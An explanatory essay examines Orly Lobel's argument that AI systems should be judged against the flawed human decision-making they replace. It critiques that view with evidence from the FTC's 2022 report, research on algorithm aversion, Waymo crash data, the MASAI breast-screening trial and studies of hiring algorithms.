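# Orly Lobel's comparative approach: judging AI against flawed human decision-making

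## What does Lobel mean by judging AI comparatively?

Orly Lobel is a law professor at the University of San Diego and the founding director of its Center for Employment and Labor Policy. She built her reputation in employment law, with work on pay gaps, the gig economy and noncompete clauses (contract terms that stop employees from moving to a rival). Since 2022 she has argued that lawmakers hold artificial intelligence to the wrong standard.

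Under Lobel's comparative approach, a regulator judges an AI system against the human decisions or existing processes it would replace, and applies the same measures to both. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she objects that laws and policy proposals on automated decisions about jobs, loans, medical care and policing treat human decision-making as the gold standard without checking how good it is. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, proposed that people could opt out of an automated system and turn to a "human fallback".

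### Three claims

The position combines three claims, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

Lobel asks whether a machine does better than the people now doing the job, not whether it is perfect. The human baseline is the measured performance of those people and their institutions. It includes their errors, delays and inconsistencies, and the people they fail to serve. In a town without a radiologist, for example, a scan-reading program is compared with no reading at all.

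An assessment of AI should count its benefits as well as its harms. Suppose a regulator lists the ways a résumé-screening program might discriminate but never asks how many good candidates it would find that recruiters now pass over. The regulator could then make the wrong decision even if everything on the list is correct.

Failing to adopt a better system also does harm, because it allows crashes, missed diagnoses or unfair refusals that the system would have prevented. This is the most demanding of the claims. The people harmed seldom know it, since no one can identify the patients an unapproved device would have saved. The claim holds only if the system really is better, which someone has to establish first. It also involves a moral judgment. A person may accept human performance as the right baseline and still think that a state is more responsible for harm it licenses than for harm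 it fails to prevent.

### How the argument developed

Psychologists began comparing simple statistical formulas with the judgment of clinicians and other experts in the 1950s, long before today's AI. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed that research in the journal *Science* and found that the formulas did as well or better in nearly every case. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein described another problem with human judgment: professionals who look at the same case reach different conclusions, and the same professional may do so on different days. Sunstein has since discussed why AI can remove noise and bias from decisions but cannot predict revolutions, cultural hits or a coin flip, in the Lawfare interview *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do*.

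Lobel applied this line of thought to the law of technology. *The Equality Machine* (2022) examines hiring, pay, credit, health care, media, dating and law enforcement, looking for places where automation could reduce discrimination. A reviewer in *Science* singled out the sentence "Progress supersedes perfection", which sums up the comparative approach. The book's conclusion is more guarded. Lobel later summarized it as saying that AI often does or can support equality, "although of course not always".

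In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel turned from the technology to its regulators. She identified six automation fallacies in AI policy debates and traced many of them to a failure to compare. Lobel (2023), in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, wrote that policy should aim for "the right amount — and the correct kind — of AI trust". Over two years, she moved from arguing for steering technology to arguing for sometimes requiring it. Lobel (2024), in *The Case for Automation Rights*, complained that public debate had largely neglected the possible need to mandate AI where it demonstrably outperforms people. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, then proposed a right to demand such systems and a duty to deploy them, and named six axes on which to compare machines and humans.

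Lobel's 2025 publications focus more on method. In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) classified regulators' tools from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial, and again called for a balanced debate about costs and benefits. She also divided the assessment of an AI system into two steps. Regulators would first compare its accuracy, safety, cost and bias with those of a human decision-maker or a nonautomated process to decide whether it is ready. They would then consider its effects on jobs, market concentration and the environment, and address those with separate policies. She doubts that one set of rules can do this for every sector. University of San Diego School of Law's *Recent Scholarship* lists no later article of hers, so her published position remains that regulators should compare AI with the alternatives, but only to decide whether it is ready.

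### The double standard

Lobel's argument rests mainly on two of the six fallacies. The other four are treating AI as fixed, ignoring the scarcity of human experts, seeing only a choice between adopting AI and banning it, and assuming that technology hurts vulnerable people most. Lobel puts the double standard first. People apply it when they condemn a machine for a fault that they tolerate, or never measure, in one another.

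Lobel's comparative test borrows Kant's principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If neither people nor machines can drive without ever crashing, regulators can't sensibly require zero crashes before they allow self-driving cars on the road. Insisting on that standard keeps human drivers at the wheel, with the crashes they cause. Lobel considers this riskier, and would instead compare the crash records of self-driving cars and human drivers. She wants the same kind of comparison for fairness, transparency and efficiency, so an official who demands that a lending algorithm explain its refusals should find out how well loan officers explain theirs.

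The Kantian principle can also set a standard higher than human performance, because Lobel's formulation refers to what humans *or machines* can currently achieve. If a developer could halve a system's error rate at modest expense, beating the average person would no longer be enough to satisfy her test. A regulator can therefore use the human baseline to judge whether a system improves on present practice, but not whether it is as good as it ought to be.

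### Risks that loom larger than gains

The other fallacy is named after loss aversion, the finding by Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Lobel sees the same asymmetry in policy, where regulators and journalists dwell on the danger of using a tool too much and overlook the danger of using it too little.

Lobel's example is software that screens X-rays and other scans. Reporters are quick to question its accuracy but rarely ask why a regulator or professional body has not approved such a system as the safest available procedure. She found the same imbalance in the European Union's draft AI Act, which dealt at length with the risks of using AI but contained nothing on the risks of declining to use it where it is better. After the Act became law, she repeated the complaint that it does not require regulators to compare a system's risks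 with those of the human process it would replace. In her view, the result is a list of prohibitions (do not collect, do not trace, do not automate) that favors whatever is already in place.

The term "loss aversion" fits only loosely here, because it describes how individuals value outcomes whose size they know, while a regulator looking at a new device often doesn't know the size of either the loss or the gain. Some of what Lobel attributes to bias could be ordinary caution about limited evidence. Her point doesn't depend on the label, though. She says explicitly that readers need not agree that the risks of adoption are overstated, only that inaction also has risks.

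### The Federal Trade Commission's 2022 report

Lobel's worked example is a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. In the 2021 Appropriations Act, Congress told the FTC to study whether and how AI could help identify and remove a range of "online harms", and to recommend laws that would advance this use. The FTC issued its 82-page report in June 2022, after commissioners approved it by four votes to one. Its main advice was that Congress should generally avoid laws that require or press platforms to use AI tools against harmful content.

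Lobel quotes or summarizes several reasons the agency gave. The tools are "rudimentary" and can produce bias and discrimination. Relying on them too much may cause more harm than it prevents. Hate speech and similar problems persist on platforms that already use automation, and the people behind such content adapt to each new filter. A law that pushes platforms to remove material quickly may also not survive First Amendment review, because platforms would block lawful speech along with unlawful speech and lose some of their discretion over what to carry.

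Lobel sees the word "rudimentary" as an example of the double standard, because it judges the tools against an ideal. The FTC made no systematic comparison with human moderators, who also make mistakes, miss the meaning of posts from other cultures and are too few for the volume. She also cites a class action by Facebook moderators over the emotional harm of viewing disturbing images all day. She argues that the persistence of hate speech doesn't show that the tools are ineffective, because the relevant comparison is with how much there would be without them, or with better tools in wider use. She thinks the arms race is a reason for government to increase its efforts. The structure of the FTC's report also reflects the asymmetry between risks and gains, with a long survey of promising applications placed between an introduction and recommendations full of warnings. Noah Phillips, the dissenting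 commissioner, similarly wrote that the report "reads as a general indictment of the technology itself".

Much of Lobel's criticism is fair, since Congress had asked how to use AI and received mostly reasons for hesitation. But she supplies no error rates for automated or human moderation, so she shows only that the comparison is missing, not that automated moderation would do better. She also doesn't answer the First Amendment objection that a law with tight removal deadlines would lead platforms to take down lawful posts, whether employees or software made the decisions. And the FTC advised against requiring companies to use AI, not against using it. It expected them to keep developing these tools with or without federal encouragement, so forgoing a law would sacrifice only the benefits of whatever additional use the law would have brought about.

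### Why people resist algorithms

Lobel attributes the pattern to four psychological biases. People favor the arrangements they already have, and they overvalue what they would have to give up. They also distrust what seems artificial. Kahneman illustrated this with vaccination, where people accept far less risk from the vaccine than from the disease. Finally, people overrate their own judgment and imagine that human decisions are easy to understand while a computer's are opaque. Kahneman predicted that self-driving cars that were "a lot safer" than human drivers would still not be safe enough for the public. Lobel calls that prediction alarming.

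The best-known evidence concerns algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even where it performs better than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies of it in 2015. Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, or watched a human forecaster, or both, or neither. They then chose whether their own bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The model's errors, rather than its better record, put participants off, so Lobel is not quite right to cite the paper as showing that people trust bots less after realizing that the bots outperform humans.

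Later experiments, several of which Lobel reviews, gave mixed evidence of aversion to algorithms. In a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Humans wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system, and radiologists rated the same advice lower when it carried that label. Andrew Prahl found in 2020 that, over twenty rounds of forecasting, people trusted an automated adviser less if it had replaced a human one than if it had been there from the start. Yet Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice when estimating quantities or predicting which songs would be popular. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own forecast, especially among experts. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more willing to use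 a model when they had even slight control over its forecasts.

People can also trust machines far too much, which Lobel calls algorithmic adoration. Her most vivid example is a Georgia Tech experiment in which participants followed a robot along plainly wrong routes toward what seemed to be a burning building. Because trust rises and falls with the task, the alternative and the degree of control, a general dislike of algorithms cannot by itself explain cautious legislation. Even a correct psychological explanation of that caution would not show that the caution is mistaken.

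### Is the reluctance always irrational?

Some algorithm aversion is plainly a mistake. Forgiving a person for an error but abandoning a machine for the same one makes no sense if the machine errs less often. But *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists this "asymmetrical forgiveness" as only one of five mechanisms. Another is ignorance of why algorithms perform well, which information can correct. A third is the belief that certain experts have knowledge that algorithms lack, which is true in some fields and false in others. The other two, the desire for agency and a moral or emotional objection to being judged by an algorithm, are not errors about performance. A patient may knowingly give up some accuracy in order to decide with a doctor.

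Lobel is sometimes too quick to see irrationality. She discusses a study of more than 306,000 insulin doses, in which people with diabetes used a dose calculator less and less from morning to evening, and suggests that tired people are more prone to irrational distrust of AI. The researchers did not draw that conclusion, and tired people may simply skip a step.

Lobel's stated position leaves more room for doubt than such passages suggest. She calls inaccuracy, manipulation, concentration of power, job loss, exclusion and security failures "real and significant" risks of automation, and she considers understating them as much an error as exaggerating them. She asks for training data that represent the whole population and for ethical choices to be made at the design stage instead of repairs later. She also allows that a demand for human decision-makers, or for privacy, may rest on moral reasons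 unrelated to measurable results. She neither defends nor denies these reasons, but she asks people who invoke them to say so openly and to state how much inaccuracy, inequity or expense they would accept in return.

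## How should a machine be compared with the people it would replace?

An official who agrees to compare a machine with the people it would replace still has to decide what to measure. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel lists six axes: performance, scale and access, opacity, traceability of failures, capacity to improve, and liability. She gives each a single line and doesn't explain how to measure it. She leaves job losses off the list because she thinks separate policies should handle them.

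### The six axes

Performance covers accuracy, consistency, safety and speed in reaching an agreed outcome. For a program that reads scans, the main figures are the share of cancers it finds and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. A hospital would need the same two figures for its radiologists, measured on similar patients under ordinary working conditions. Lobel points out that in early experiments on predicting reoffending, researchers told the human participants how accurate they were as they went along, which inflated their scores. Consistency has to be tested separately, for example by showing several people the same file and counting how often their answers differ.

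Scale and access concern how many people get a decision, how long they wait and what they pay. A study of accuracy leaves out everyone who never reaches a specialist. It can also make a machine look more useful than it is, if the machine flags patients whom no clinic has room to treat.

A decision is opaque when it is hard to find out why it was made. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate how transparent people can be. They review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too, and argue that AI does little worse in some respects and better in others. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues likewise blame the higher standard on a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological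 Society. In *The Transparency Machine*, written for the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog's 2023 symposium on *The Equality Machine*, Talia Gillis gives the example of a mortgage broker who quotes one borrower a higher rate than another. The first borrower may be more likely to default or have nowhere else to go, or the broker may be prejudiced, and it may be impossible to tell which. With a pricing algorithm, an investigator can at least examine the basis of the offer.

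Equal opacity doesn't settle how transparent a machine should be, however. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes Zerilli and colleagues' argument, which it reduces to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful. If a bank can cheaply make its lending program explain refusals, its loan officers' poor explanations are no reason to leave the program opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situations. The comparison with people is still useful for finding out whether switching to software would reduce transparency. An auditor could study the loan officers' past decisions and the reasons they gave, try to predict their new decisions, and then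 do the same for the program.

Traceability concerns how many failures come to light, how soon, and whether anyone can find the cause. Mark Lemley, in *Discrimination and the Human Algorithm*, supports the comparative approach ("all advantages are comparative") and thinks machines are easier to trace because they "have to show their work". He argues that a judge who gives a man a longer sentence than a woman never mentions sex when explaining it. Investigators can also run a program again on new cases, which they can't do with last year's recruiters, but they need access. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the first study of deployed hiring algorithms from one vendor across many employers, was possible only because the vendor, pymetrics, agreed to supply its data.

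In *Reply to the Dream Team*, her response to the symposium, Lobel asks for a "dynamic comparative lens" that considers how much better people and algorithms could each become. Improvement would appear as a falling error rate, but error rates can also rise. Bugga and Price, in *Cycles and Loops*, explain how a medical AI system that starts out unbiased can absorb bias from the doctors whose records it learns from. Minority patients then get worse results, distrust the system and withdraw from care, which leaves fewer records about them and makes their results worse still. A regulator would need error rates for each group, measured repeatedly, to notice this.

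Lobel lists liability as a basis for comparison but doesn't explain what to compare. Sensible measures would be how many injured people receive any compensation, how long it takes, and whether the cost falls on whoever could have prevented the injury. In *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, Albert and Brown (2024) argue that tort and criminal law constrain some machine judgments poorly, leading to either too much regulation or too little control. But legislators can rewrite the rules on who pays, so a machine's disadvantage in liability is not inherent in the technology.

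### Comparisons that mislead

Critics of AI often retell two stories that Lobel uses to illustrate the fallacy of treating the technology as fixed. Amazon built a program to rate job applicants, and it learned from data about mostly male employees to mark down signs that an applicant was a woman. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in her 2017 study *Gender Shades* that facial analysis programs were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Lobel does not dispute either result, but she objects to the conclusion that the technology as a whole has failed, since developers can correct a program and change its training data. She adds that people who retell the Amazon story tend to leave out that the company tested the tool for bias and never deployed it.

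The Amazon case only partly supports Lobel. The company caught the fault, which suggests that testing is useful, but it abandoned the program, so the episode is poor evidence that such systems improve. *Can We Build an Equality Machine?*, Arnow-Richman's introduction to the symposium, likewise treats machine failures as chances to observe and correct bias, but admits that this response is "hardly inevitable". It would take a second test to show whether facial analysis has improved, and Lobel gives no later error rates. Her point about change also applies to favorable results, because a regulator who approved last year's version of a program has not tested this year's.

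Comparing a machine with human experts sets an unrealistic baseline if it ignores how scarce those experts are. Lobel's example is a headline about a scan-reading program that does only as well as two highly trained radiologists, or slightly worse. Most patients will never have two such experts look at their scan.

She also criticizes debates that consider only adopting a technology or banning it. Legislators discuss facial recognition mostly in terms of bans, when they could punish misuse and regulate how agencies store the data. Evaluators make the same mistake when they compare a machine with people but never test a division of labor between them.

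The fallacy about distribution is the assumption that automation always hurts vulnerable people most. Whether it does has to be measured, and the result can depend on whether an evaluator pools all jobs or examines each one separately. Pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play online games. According to Bornstein's *The Machine in the Mirror*, *The Equality Machine* says these games hide applicants' identities and may lead to more diverse hiring. Bommasani and colleagues examined the company's recommendations from 2018 to 2022. Overall, its programs recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may suspect discrimination when it is below four-fifths. But in 10.6% of the jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below four-fifths, and those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black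 candidates.

Hiding identity did not remove the disparities. The figures don't show that recruiters would have been fairer, because no employer in the study screened the same applicants by hand. The evidence fits the view of Bornstein, who largely agrees with Lobel, that some tools magnify existing bias and that people have to audit and correct them regularly.

### An invented screening program

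In an invented example, a health service has 10,000 patients to screen, 100 of whom have cancer. Its specialists reach only 60% of the patients, and cancer is equally common among those they reach and those they don't. They detect 90% of the cancers in the patients they examine, so they find 54. A machine reaches everyone and detects 85%, so it finds 85. The specialists raise false alarms for 4% of the healthy patients they examine, and the machine for 7%.

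| Arrangement | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, reaching 60% of patients | 54 | 238 |
| Machine for everyone | 85 | 693 |
| Specialists for 60%, machine for the rest | 88 | 515 |
| More specialists, reaching 90% | 81 | 356 |

For a patient who can see a specialist, the machine is worse on both measures. It finds more cancers overall only because it reaches more people. Replacing the specialists with it would result in 31 more cancers found and about 455 more false alarms, or nearly 15 for each extra cancer.

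The comparison alone is not enough to judge whether that is a good exchange. A false alarm may mean a second scan and an anxious week, or a needless biopsy, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The health service should prefer the machine to its present arrangement if it thinks finding one cancer is worth 20 false alarms, but not if its limit is ten. It can partly avoid this choice by keeping the specialists and using the machine in place of everyone else, which finds more cancers than the machine alone and raises fewer false alarms. An official who considered only adopting or banning the machine would miss this option.

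The harm from not adopting the machine also depends on how well it would work in practice and what the service could do instead. Compared with using the machine for everyone, not adopting it would leave 31 more cancers undetected. That number would fall to 16 if the machine detected only 70% of cancers in ordinary clinics, and to zero if it detected 54%. If the service could hire enough specialists to reach 90% of patients, the machine would find only four more cancers than the specialists would, with about 337 more false alarms.

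### The same error everywhere

An average error rate doesn't show whether the same people are misjudged each time. When one recruiter misjudges an applicant, the next may see her differently, but a program used by every employer repeats its mistake wherever she applies. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's only crop.

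Bommasani and colleagues looked for the effect in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics. The company keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can count against several applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, the company's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. The researchers compared this with chance by calculating how often ten different applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. The actual rate was higher, whatever the number of applications. They then scored 939 applicants on 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people would need to apply to about 25 jobs to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

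The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Competent recruiters would repeatedly reject less qualified applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. Kline's team removed that source of repeated rejection by making its résumés about equally appealing. The 108 companies also used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening, and neither study included real applicants assessed only by people.

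*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the best reply to the monoculture objection. People make correlated errors too. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. And if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared program changes who goes without a job but doesn't leave more people without one. If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and the rankings are random, every candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, whether the firms share a ranking or each use their own. A single program may also make discrimination easier to find and eliminate.

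Hedden and Raghavan concede more on information, accepting that several independent assessments contain more information than one, and that a program that always picks the safest-looking candidates may never discover good ones of an unfamiliar kind. In their simulations, a shared program that averaged many assessments hired better candidates than separate programs did, though they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. They also expect competition to limit the damage from a shared program, since a firm gains by finding good people whom the program overlooks. They cite a 2025 result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings collectively do at least half as well as they possibly could.

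The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not carry over to medicine, where diagnosing one patient does not prevent another from being diagnosed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared program excludes more people when everyone above a set score succeeds. If two specialists each detect 90% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%. In reality some tumors are hard for anyone to see, so they would miss between 1% and 10%. A patient who takes one scan to two hospitals with the same program gets the same answer twice, so if that program detects 85% of cancers, both hospitals miss the same 15%. A regulator therefore needs to measure how much a second opinion adds, as well as how good the first one is.

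### Today's process or a better one?

In *The Health Equity Machine?*, Roberts quotes the test in Lobel's book of whether an algorithm is "safer, fairer, and more unbiased relative to what came before it". This wording compares the algorithm with the existing process. The "ought implies can" test in *The Law of AI for Good* is broader, and would also allow comparison with a better-run human process. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because almost any software looks good next to a neglected service. In the invented example, hiring specialists reduces the machine's advantage from 31 cancers to four.

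Care for the elderly is a harder case, because the alternative to robots may be a different way of organizing society. Lobel reports that robots improve patients' mood and functioning and relieve the people who look after them. Tamir and Kenneth, in *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A “Mature Position”*, worry that a country which turns to robots too quickly will miss the chance to rethink care. Looking after someone can build empathy in the person who does it, so a democracy might decide it wants more people in care work. Lobel takes the danger of complacency seriously, but she replies that inaction is as dangerous as imperfect action when the tools to help exist, and that critics who refuse to take part leave the design of technology to a few.

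Her reply is sound when nobody intends to carry out the reforms. Comparing a robot with an imaginary, generously staffed care system is the same mistake as comparing a self-driving car with a perfect driver. But the comparison should include any reform that has a budget and a starting date, because that is a real option. Officials should be just as strict about the machine, and judge it as it will run in an ordinary care home. They should also ask whether buying it would end the pressure to hire, since care homes may then never get the extra staff.

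### Questioning the goal

Lobel's first axis measures performance against "desired outcomes", which someone has to choose. For each client, pymetrics trains a program to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. An evaluator could show that the program finds similar people more reliably than recruiters do, yet never ask whether new employees should resemble current ones.

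*Digital dreams* (Vido, 2023), a review of the book in the Australian magazine *Inside Story*, raises this kind of objection about the workplace. Lobel describes software that lets employees report misconduct and share grievances. Vido responds that employers, lobbyists and lawmakers spent decades weakening workers' ability to organize, and that such tools seem to leave the data with the employer. Software could process complaints better than a personnel office without changing the imbalance of power. Vido is more persuaded by cases where people use AI to find a pattern and then act on it themselves. In one of Lobel's examples, researchers used AI to review 340,000 reports of injuries and deaths involving medical devices and found that 67% concerned women. The software replaced no one, because the review would have been impossible without it.

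The best answer to the objection is that automation makes goals easier to see. A loan officer never has to say how much accuracy in predicting defaults the bank should give up to reduce disparities between groups. Gillis argues that a lender using an algorithm has to confront that question, and Lobel wants democratic deliberation to settle such conflicts. This is an advantage where the public can see what the designers chose. But Pymetrics's clients selected their own model employees, and applicants had no say.

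## Does AI outperform people in the fields she cites?

*The Law of AI for Good* surveys promising uses of AI, from flood forecasting to medical diagnosis, but Lobel says she is not evaluating them and asks policymakers to do that work. Some of the examples did need evaluation. For instance, she credits Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, with contributing to "immense" medical breakthroughs, but five years before her paper, the news site STAT had reported on internal IBM documents describing unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

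Lobel was less cautious by 2024, when she wrote in *Automation Rights* that in civil rights, access to justice and public administration, AI systems "have been proven safer, fairer, or more accurate" than people and existing systems. She wants to base legal duties on that superiority, so it matters how well the evidence supports it. Researchers have compared AI with people in driving, medicine, hiring and the courts.

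### Driving

Lobel writes that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error and that autonomous vehicles could lower this figure dramatically. Her source is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in a chain of events, and in 94% of crashes they assigned that reason to a driver.

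NHTSA warns readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If someone takes an icy, badly lit bend too fast, an investigator may record the speed as the critical reason, and the crash then counts toward the 94% regardless of the ice and the lighting. Lobel describes the crashes as "serious", but that is her word, and NHTSA studied crashes in which at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing because of damage.

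The figure also lacks the comparison that Lobel's own test requires. It describes how crashes begin when people drive, not how often people crash per mile or whether a computer would do better. A computer can also make the most common driver errors, which were failing to notice something (41%) and making bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap (33%).

Proper comparisons now exist for one self-driving car company, Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel. They calculated the human baseline from police-reported crashes and mileage for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in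 collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types they examined.

Those researchers work for Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. The main difficulty was counting the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies had to tell NHTSA about even trivial scrapes, but about half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone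 complained of pain and then left the scene.

That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that they avoid crashes by braking so abruptly that other drivers hit them.

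Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. They cover crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
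| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Much of the variation between cities comes from the human baseline. Waymo's injury crash rate is only slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but the rate for human drivers is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. The results also depend on which crashes are counted. When IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes in an earlier period, with or without injuries, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher.

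Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes hurt someone, rising to 44% when the cars had passengers, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but they can't explain the lower number of crashes. Airbags also inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, the same reduction as for injuries.

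The human baseline also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for measuring Waymo's effect on today's roads, but Lobel's "ought implies can" test would also permit a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, as a baseline. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

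How far the result extends remains uncertain. Waymo's figures cover surface streets only. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo did not drive on freeways without a human during the IIHS study, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars can also request guidance from remote staff in unusual situations. The company has not driven far enough for a conclusion about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

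Lobel names Tesla and Uber alongside Waymo as leaders in autonomous driving, but companies don't have to publish their mileage, and without it nobody can calculate a crash rate. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crashes across all companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. But driverless cars could have a safer mix of crashes and still crash more often overall. The evidence that Waymo outperforms human drivers on city streets is now much better than anything Lobel had in 2024, but it doesn't establish the same for other companies or for the driverless trucks whose legal treatment she criticizes.

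### Medicine

Lobel says AI can diagnose some conditions, including breast cancer, skin cancer and retinal disease, more accurately than doctors. The evidence is best for breast screening, because Swedish researchers have tested the use of AI there in MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the riskiest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

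Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control group. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and may have been missed at the earlier one, because finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

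The 76 additional cancers found at screening far outnumber the 11 interval cancers avoided. Some of the remaining cancers may be tumors that the next screening round would have caught in time, and some may be harmless. Researchers will need longer follow-up to learn how many belong to each group.

MASAI is strong evidence for using AI in breast screening, especially as the control group received a standard of reading that many patients never get. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not show that AI is more accurate than doctors. A study at a Stockholm hospital, reported by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in 2023, came closer to testing that. Two radiologists and an AI program independently read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. Reading by the program alone led to 246 detected cancers, and reading by the two radiologists led to 250. Radiologists still discussed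 the flagged scans and decided whom to call back. This is evidence that a program can match two radiologists as a first reader, which is impressive but less than Lobel claims. The study also did not test AI nursing assistants or AI-assisted surgery, where she says AI already outperforms health professionals.

### Hiring

Lobel writes that automated screening of job applicants is "often comparatively more predictive and inclusive than human screening". She cites *Hiring as Exploration*, a 2020 working paper by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman. They used a large American company's recruitment records to compare its recruiters with several programs that chose applicants for interview.

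Li and colleagues built two hiring programs and compared them with human recruiters. The first, a conventional program, learned from past hiring and favored applicants who resembled earlier successes. The applicants it selected were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The second program gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, because the company would learn more from interviewing them. It also beat the recruiters at predicting who would be hired, and it more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected.

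The paper therefore supports both parts of Lobel's claim only for the exploring program. The conventional design, which Li and colleagues describe as typical of modern hiring software, was more predictive but less inclusive. No employer had used the programs to make real decisions, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have fared.

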